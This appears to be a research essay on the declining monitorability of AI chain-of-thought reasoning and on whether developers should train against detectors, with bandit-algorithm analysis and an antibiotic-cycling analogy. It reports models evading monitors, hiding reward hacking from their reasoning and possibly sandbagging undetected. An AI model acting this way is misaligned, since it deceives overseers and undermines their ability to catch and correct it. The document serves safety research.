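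Until recently, more training seemed to reduce this control. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that larger models had somewhat more control, but that control fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with longer reasoning. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the joint warning, said that Astra's control instead grew during reinforcement learning. He was then looking for the cause at OpenAI. He also found that across several generations of models, control correlated strongly with the ability to work without a chain of thought. In their November study, Pachocki and colleagues concluded that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control.

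Korbak attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence. But if intelligence alone determined control, models of similar ability from different companies would have similar control. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any model available in October 2026, and that even the weaker Gemini models tended to have more than OpenAI's. Nobody had noticed when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the test did not yet exist. Anthropic's Claude models also had much more control than OpenAI's before Astra. The companies' data or training methods must therefore matter too, unless the test suits some companies' models better.

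One possible mechanism is indirect training pressure. OpenAI tries not to score the chain of thought, and it hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users partly to avoid having to supervise it. But as Pachocki explains, current models mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* showed that training on outputs alone can affect the chain of thought, so never scoring the reasoning doesn't guarantee that it is free from training pressure.

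### When rewards depended on the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic have also both disclosed breaking this rule by mistake, by letting some training rewards depend on chains of thought. OpenAI found no substantial loss of monitorability as a result. Anthropic's mistake may explain Claude's greater control, but so could many other differences between the companies.

Google has published more direct evidence, in a passage Cheng quotes from the safety document for Gemini 4 Argon. The company analysed a small training run, unconnected with any released model, in which rewards could depend on the model's reasoning. It looked for reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it properly. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that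 the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model hacked 1,000 tasks at the start and that the number of hacks grew by the same 26%. The totals would then be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |

The true number of hacks would have risen by more than a quarter, but a developer who counted only those mentioned in the reasoning would see a fall of about 10% and might conclude that training was working.

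In a comparable run where rewards could not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about equally often throughout. Both runs should have grown similarly in capability, so training pressure is a more convincing explanation than capability growth. But this is only one small run, so it doesn't tell us how much harm a brief mistake does in a much larger one. OpenAI's result may look reassuring because little of its training was affected, or because its checks were too weak to detect the harm.

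### How much of the decline is drift

The reported causes fall into three groups, although some belong in more than one:

| Reported cause | Likely effect | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | Models can do more without writing | Growth in capability |
| Recurrent depth | Models can do more without writing | Design choice |
| Training on text written by models | More control over the reasoning | Design choice, perhaps passing on the effects of earlier pressure |
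| Reinforcement learning | More control over the reasoning | Growth in capability, indirect training pressure or both |
| Rewards that depend on the reasoning | Less mention of misbehaviour | Training pressure |

Models have become better at solving ordinary maths problems without a chain of thought, even though they gain nothing by hiding how they solve them. Perplexity, which developers can measure before any reinforcement learning, predicts much of this improvement. At least part of the decline is therefore probably restless decay, meaning that chain-of-thought monitoring would have become less reliable even if nobody had used it.

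But drift does not explain everything. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to and that, unlike Sol, it sometimes tried to evade a monitor merely because it knew about it. Growth in capability may have made this behaviour possible, but it can't explain why the same finished model changes its behaviour in response to knowing about a monitor.

*Astra is hard to monitor* cites the uneven decline in monitorability as a further sign of a response. The largest declines came in tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, where a model's reasoning could count against it. But Astra may also no longer need to write much for these tasks, in which case drift could produce the same pattern. OpenAI could distinguish a response from drift by comparing innocent and incriminating tasks that require equal amounts of written reasoning.

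The same commentary argues that the overall decline was too large for capability alone to explain, because it was larger than earlier models suggested it would be. This is a reason to look for another cause, but weak evidence for any particular one. Better pretraining and recurrent depth could also reinforce each other's effects, which would make it impossible to divide the decline neatly between them.

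So the claim that much of the decline is drift is well supported for what models can do without writing, but much less certain for their control over what they write. That control might come from capability, from indirect pressure, or from data that earlier models produced under pressure. Developers still have some control over drift, since they chose to use recurrent depth and can decide how much of it to use in future models. In the UK institute's interviews, experts disagreed about whether designs that reason mainly in activations will take over. Taylor and colleagues report that many thought training models to be easier to oversee could become central to oversight as models come to need less written reasoning.

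### Limits of the comparisons

OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it first released, so scores for "Sol" in two documents may describe different versions. It also revises its tests and graders. A small difference between two models' published scores could therefore come from a change in the version or the test, but the rise in control from 16.1% to 60.9% is probably too large to be explained this way.

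Evasion is harder to measure because successful cases leave no flags. Testers can partly solve this problem by telling a model to misbehave, since they then know what the monitor should find. OpenAI's tests of this kind measure what Astra can do when told to, not how often it would do so on its own. From one set of these tests, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model secretly underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's records contain no such cases, but this is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

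## How the choice of model changes the choice of method

A developer who believes that payoffs are fixed should find the best alignment method and then use it freely. If payoffs respond to the developer's choices, using the method freely could make it stop working. The table compares the policies that follow from each model of payoffs. None of the theories is specifically about detectors, so the last column is an inference from them.

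| Payoffs | When to commit | How to weigh old evidence | Whether to randomise | Whether to train on a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Once one method is clearly better | Count all of it equally | Only to explore | Yes, if it helps, since use does no damage |
| Drifting | Never for good | Discount it by age | Only to explore | Yes, while the detector still works |
| Falling with use | Until another method's current payoff is higher | Rely on each method's last few uses, however old | No need | Sparingly, since each use leaves less for later checks |
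| Set in advance by an adversary | Never completely | Count it all, corrected for how often each method was used | Yes | Yes, if it helps, since payoffs don't react |
| Set by an adversary that reacts | For long enough to see the reaction | Ignore results from just after a switch | Sometimes, but it can't undo a reaction | Only if the damage is unlikely or reversible |
| Set by strategic arms | After the arms have reported their value, while the best one complies | Use early reports to set a demand, then check that the arm meets it | No need | Only if honest behaviour earns more than evasion |

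A developer should use a good detector before it fades if it decays through drift, but save it for the most important checks if it decays with use.

The strategic model is more encouraging when some arms don't respond to incentives. Braverman and colleagues adapt their mechanism to a mixture of strategic arms and arms that pass on everything they receive. In the long run, the chooser gets about as much as the best unresponsive arm yields, or the second-best strategic arm if that is higher. One method that models can't influence would therefore set a minimum for the developer's results, provided the developer could measure that method's true payoff.

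### The case for assuming fixed payoffs

The fixed model is the simplest of these, and it has advantages for a developer with few rounds. Suppose method A has a payoff of 0.8 and method B a payoff of 0.6, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A developer who tries each method once and keeps the one that scored higher will pick A about 92% of the time. Over 20 models, the expected regret is about 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from trying B and the rest from the risk of keeping B. In the same situation, EXP3, the randomised algorithm for adversarial payoffs, guarantees a regret of at most about 14.

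This result still holds if the payoff decays slightly. If A's payoff falls by 0.01 with each use, it is still 0.62 on the nineteenth use, so the developer who ignored the decay would have made the right choice every time. More elaborate models are worth using only when payoffs change enough, within the rounds available, to alter the ranking of the methods.

The assumption of fixed payoffs is most plausible for a method that exerts no training pressure, such as a held-out detector used on models trained without it. Even then, the detector may work better or worse as models become more capable. The assumption is least plausible for a detector used in the reward, as the sharp switch from honesty to deception in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector study shows.

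### Algorithms for both random and adversarial payoffs

Auer and Chiang's algorithm is one of several that work for both random and adversarial payoffs. Another, from Bubeck and Slivkins's *The Best of Both Worlds* (2012), starts by assuming that payoffs come from fixed distributions and keeps testing that assumption. If the payoffs stop fitting it, the algorithm switches permanently to a version of EXP3. Over T rounds, its regret grows only like a power of log T if the payoffs are random, and roughly like the square root of T if they are not.

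Zimmert and Seldin (2021), in *Tsallis-INF*, achieved this without any test or switch. Their algorithm keeps an estimate L<sub>i</sub> of each arm's total loss, where the loss in a round is 1 minus the payoff, and chooses arm i with probability

$$p_i = \frac{4}{\eta^2 (L_i - x)^2}$$

Here η sets the speed of learning, and x is the number below all the losses that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An arm's probability falls with the square of its losses, much more slowly than the exponential fall in EXP3. With two arms and an η of 0.1, an arm whose estimated losses are 100 higher than the other's still has a probability of about 3%. An exponential rule with the same η would choose it about once in 22,000 rounds. Because of the slower fall, the algorithm explores enough without a separate exploration rule.

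Against an oblivious adversary, regret is of the order of √(KT) for K arms. With random payoffs it is of the order of

$$\sum_{i \ne \text{best}} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}$$

where Δ<sub>i</sub> is the gap between arm i's average payoff and that of the best arm. For two arms that differ by 0.2, over a million rounds, these expressions come to about 1,400 and 70. For ten methods and 20 models, the first is already 14 before any constant factors, so a company choosing a method once per model gains little from the guarantee.

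More rounds wouldn't make these algorithms safe against an opponent that responds, because the algorithms control ordinary regret. That regret can be zero even when the developer's first choice has ruined every method. The test in Bubeck and Slivkins's algorithm might detect the fall in payoffs, but only after the choice that caused it.

Being able to recover from mistakes helps here. Arora and colleagues cite a result by Ryabko and Hutter that a chooser can eventually learn to do well in any environment that allows quick recovery, and they note that an opponent with a short memory also allows it. Saved versions of a model give a developer some ability to recover, and so can detectors that have never been used in training.

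Braverman and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm with low adversarial regret can also earn a good payoff in some equilibrium among strategic arms. If none can, a developer would have to choose between preparing for adversarial arms and preparing for strategic ones.

### The dispute over training on detectors

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should reward only a model's final output and never train on a detector that reads its reasoning or activations. Developers need these detectors to catch misbehavior, and a model trained to satisfy them may misbehave in ways they no longer reveal. He also thinks the temptation to train on them is strong, because doing so makes a model look better immediately, while much of the later harm falls on other people.

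Zvi's main evidence is OpenAI's 2025 experiment with a chain-of-thought monitor in the reward. At first, the monitor made the agent more capable without making it cheat more, but with further training the agent learned to evade it. His explanation is that honest work is the easier way to satisfy a monitor, but evasion earns more reward once the model finds it. A developer who stopped early enough could in principle keep the benefit, but would need another detector to know when to stop.

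*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively defends training against monitors. Developers already train on imperfect measures whenever they reward answers that a person or program rates highly, and the post considers current models fairly well aligned as a result. It quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who sees no fundamental reason why training on behaviour should be acceptable and training on activations forbidden. He thinks this depends on facts that nobody has yet established.

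The post proposes training on several strong detectors of different kinds and holding others out. Each detector used in training keeps some forms of misbehaviour from being rewarded. If the forms that escape all of them are hard enough to learn, good behaviour becomes the easiest way to get the reward. The post cites Josh Levy's observation that the monitor in OpenAI's experiment had access to the agent's reasoning but not its actions. A monitor with access to both might have made honest work easier than evasion.

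Bronson Schoen, whom the post also quotes, replies that everything depends on having a held-out detector. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning behind it, and one who trains on reasoning can still check activations, but one who trains on activations has no deeper level left to check. Schoen also objects that AI companies tend to treat a training technique as harmless until someone proves otherwise, when they should have to show it is harmless before using it.

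Nanda answers that activations can support many different detectors. If training defeats a simple probe, a more complex probe or a probe for a different property may still work. He worries more about developers who keep retraining a probe as the model changes, because this could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. The experiments with updated probes are some evidence against this, since fresh probes could still rank dishonest answers above honest ones almost perfectly afterwards. But the experiments covered only two properties, and much longer training might give a different result.

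The kind of reward may matter as much as the kind of detector. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that training reduced monitorability when rewards for the chain of thought conflicted with rewards for the final output. A penalty for reasoning about cheating creates such a conflict if cheating can still earn the output reward, while a reward for clear writing may not create one. The post also suggests using a flag to find the cause of misbehaviour, such as a faulty test, and correcting that instead of penalising the model.

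Developers now mostly train a model and then evaluate it to see what they have made. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues that this is expensive guesswork. That is a good reason to want more guidance during training, but it doesn't show that a detector will remain accurate when it is used to provide that guidance.

Steven Byrnes offers a narrower defence in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He accepts the usual objection but thinks the human brain avoids it. On his account, prediction errors change people's beliefs, while rewards that depend on those beliefs change only people's desires, so the rewards can't distort the beliefs they depend on. Applying this to a language model would require separating its beliefs from its desires, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

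A complete ban would also be difficult to keep. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that one technical error at Anthropic went unnoticed for a long time and affected several models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, had already been affected by an earlier error. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether to avoid training against its chain of thought. A general check afterwards might miss the damage. Redwood Research's review of a similar mistake at OpenAI points out that a model could stop showing one rare but important warning sign while its overall monitorability score stayed the same, though OpenAI staff thought this unlikely.

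### When training on a detector raises the risk

The two sides agree that training on a detector can produce both better models and models that evade it. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* works out which effect is larger in a simple case. Let a be the probability that ordinary training produces an aligned model, d the probability that it produces a misaligned model the detector can catch, and u the probability that it produces a misaligned model the detector can't catch. Training on the detector removes the misaligned models it can catch, so the other two outcomes become more likely.

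The post lets R stand for how much this training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetectably misaligned ones. If R is 1, training favours neither. The probability of undetectable misalignment then rises from u to u/(a + u). For this probability not to rise, R must satisfy

$$R \ge 1 + \frac{d}{a}$$

Suppose a is 0.6, d is 0.3 and u is 0.1. If R is 1, the chance of an aligned model rises from 60% to about 86%, but the chance of an undetectably misaligned one also rises, from 10% to 14%. R must be at least 1.5 to prevent the second rise. If a is only 0.3 and d is 0.6, R must be at least 3. Finding detectable misbehaviour in many separately trained models is therefore a reason to be more cautious about training it away, even though it provides more examples to train on.

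Developers would need to estimate R, and the post suggests doing this by training on some detectors and evaluating with others. A commenter doubts that anyone has enough independent detectors for this, and recommends keeping monitors as far from training as possible, partly because companies have an incentive to declare success and training against the monitors would remove the most obvious evidence that they were wrong. The author responds that some failures are frequent and individually minor, and that developers gain little by watching them recur. The commenter's objection seems stronger for rare, serious misbehaviour, where a developer has few other chances to notice that training went wrong.

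### Selecting models with a held-out detector

Even when a detector is kept out of the reward, there is some selection pressure on models to evade it, and Zvi argues that this pressure grows every time the detector's findings are used in a way that affects a later model. He quotes OpenAI's concern that developers who fix only the faults a monitor catches may push models towards cheating that it can't catch. OpenAI had found no evidence of this effect at the time.

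Discarding a model and starting again is the gentlest kind of selection and corresponds to an R of 1 in the previous example. But a pass is weaker evidence of alignment if the developer keeps trying until something passes. Take again a detector that passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, with one model in ten aligned on average. Suppose the developer's training ideas are equally likely to be good, so that 20% of models are aligned, or to share a flaw, so that none are. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If ten models fail before one passes, that model's chance is about 19%, because the failures are evidence of a shared flaw.

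The problem is worse if the developer builds new models from those that passed. Among 100 models, 10 are aligned and 90 are not, and the detector passes 9 of each kind. The developer makes small changes to these 18 models and tests the new models with the same detector. If the misaligned ones passed because of a feature that survives these changes, nearly all their successors will pass too. A second pass then adds almost no information, and about half the models are still misaligned. A developer who treated the second pass as independent evidence would put the chance of alignment at 90%.

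A developer can limit this damage by making the final decision with a detector that had no part in choosing which ideas to pursue. Recording how many models failed before one passed also helps. An outside evaluator could report only whether the model passed, since detailed results make it easier to adjust the next model to the test. The final detector will still lose some value each time the developer acts on its results, so a company that releases many models will need to replace it eventually.

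### Is the gain worth the risk?

Suppose training on a detector would improve the current model by 2 units of payoff. With probability 0.3, it would also damage the detector, at a cost of 0.5 in each of 20 later rounds. The expected loss is

$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 20 = 3$$

This expected loss is more than the gain of 2, so the developer should not train. The expected loss equals the gain when the probability of damage is 0.2, and training is the better choice below that probability.

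The number of later rounds matters just as much as the probability of damage. If that probability is 0.3, training is worthwhile when the detector would be useful for at most 13 more rounds. A developer who expects drift to make the detector useless after ten rounds should train on it now, for an expected loss of 1.5. Under a model with fixed payoffs, the probability of damage is zero, so training is always worthwhile.

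If the developer could learn for certain whether training would damage the detector, it would train in the 70% of cases where training was safe and hold back in the rest. Its expected gain would be 1.4, compared with zero for always holding back and an expected loss of 1 for always training. Experiments on smaller models would therefore be worth up to 1.4 units if they gave a reliable answer, and less if they didn't.

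A second, held-out detector could also change the decision. Suppose it would reduce the cost of losing the first detector from 0.5 to 0.3 per round. The expected loss falls to 1.8, and training becomes worthwhile. But if the same training might damage both detectors, some of that protection disappears. When c is the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed, the expected loss is

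$$0.3 \times 20 \times (0.3 + 0.2c) = 1.8 + 1.2c$$

This exceeds 2 when c is greater than one sixth. The second detector justifies training on the first only if the developer is fairly confident that the two won't fail together.

These calculations treat all losses as comparable. If the damaged detector was the only one likely to reveal a catastrophe, a loss of 0.5 per round could be far too low, and a much smaller probability of damage would rule out training on it.

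### A trial of rotating antibiotics

Medicine has a longer history than alignment research of using methods that lose their effect. Antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to spread, so doctors have proposed varying the drugs they use. Mathematical models predicted that relying on one drug for long periods would favour resistance more than changing drugs frequently would.

van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance*, tested this in eight intensive care units in five European countries. Under cycling, a unit preferred one of three groups of antibiotics for six weeks, then moved to the next. Under mixing, it changed its preference with every consecutive treatment. Each unit used one strategy for nine months and the other for another nine, with a month between them. Chance determined which came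 first.

The researchers swabbed all patients in each unit once a month. They found resistant bacteria in 168 of 745 patients during cycling (23%) and 184 of 853 during mixing (22%). After adjustment for other differences, the rate during mixing was 1.04 times the rate during cycling (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.29). Deaths in intensive care didn't differ either.

The trial could have missed a moderate effect, because the researchers had planned for 921 patients per strategy to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, and neither strategy reached that number. *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing* (van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues, 2022) later examined 1,613 admissions from seven of the units and found that 7.3% of patients acquired resistant bacteria during their stay under cycling and 5.1% under mixing, a difference that chance could explain. Staff also took fewer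 samples during mixing, which may have hidden some cases. In an earlier study of a single unit, *Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling Strategy of Antibiotic Use* (2016), acquisition was higher under mixing, at 19.3% of patients compared with 15.4% under cycling, excluding an outbreak. That difference was not significant either.

This is roughly what the theory of decay with use would predict, since it holds that the order of use doesn't affect the total payoff. Both strategies in the trial used similar amounts of each antibiotic and differed mainly in the order. For alignment, this is a modest reason to doubt that switching between detectors will preserve them if the total training on each stays the same.

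The trial didn't test whether holding a method in reserve works, because neither strategy did so. The researchers also couldn't make a useful comparison with ordinary practice, because antibiotic use before the trial varied too much between units. All three groups of drugs belong to the same broad family, the beta-lactams, and some bacteria resist several of them at once. Less closely related drugs might have given a different result, and detectors with different weaknesses might too.

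Bacteria and AI models also differ in deeper ways. New patients bring in bacteria from outside, so a hospital unit doesn't fully control how much resistance its drugs face. A developer has more control over what a new model inherits from earlier ones. A model might also learn about a detector by reading about it, which bacteria can't do with a drug. Most importantly, a laboratory can test directly whether a drug still works on a sample of bacteria, while a developer often has no equally reliable way to discover that a detector has stopped working.

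### How many methods a field should keep alive

If payoffs are fixed, a research field needs to pursue several methods only until the evidence shows clearly which is best. Zollman's simulations show the danger of abandoning a good method too early, but once the evidence is clear, further work on the worse methods is wasted. A field whose payoffs can collapse has a reason to keep some alternatives going permanently.

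Suppose the field's main method has a payoff of 0.8 and an alternative has a payoff of 0.6. Giving the alternative a tenth of the work lowers the average payoff by 0.02 per round. If the main method's payoff collapses to 0.2, a field that has kept using the alternative can switch to it immediately. A field that abandoned it might need five rounds to rebuild the skills and tools, losing 0.4 in each, or 2 in total. Keeping the alternative in use is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a collapse is more than 1% per round. If payoffs are fixed, that chance is zero, and the field should eventually stop using the alternative.

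The value of more methods depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. Suppose each method has a 20% chance of failing over some period. The failures may be independent, or there may be a 10% chance that a shared cause, such as a new model design, makes every method fail at once.

| Methods in use | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
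| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 10% |

When methods can all fail from the same cause, adding a second method helps a good deal, but adding a third and fourth hardly helps. For example, four monitors that all read the chain of thought could fail together if models stopped needing to write out their reasoning. A field would gain more from adding one method that relied on different evidence, such as activations or records of a model's actions, even if that method currently worked less well.

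Researchers can partly measure this dependence by training a model against one detector and checking how much worse the others become. These tests can't rule out a shared weakness that appears only in more capable models, so researchers would have to repeat them as models improve. Funders would also have to support some methods that look second-best, perhaps through long-term grants to the groups that maintain them, for as long as the leading methods might fail.
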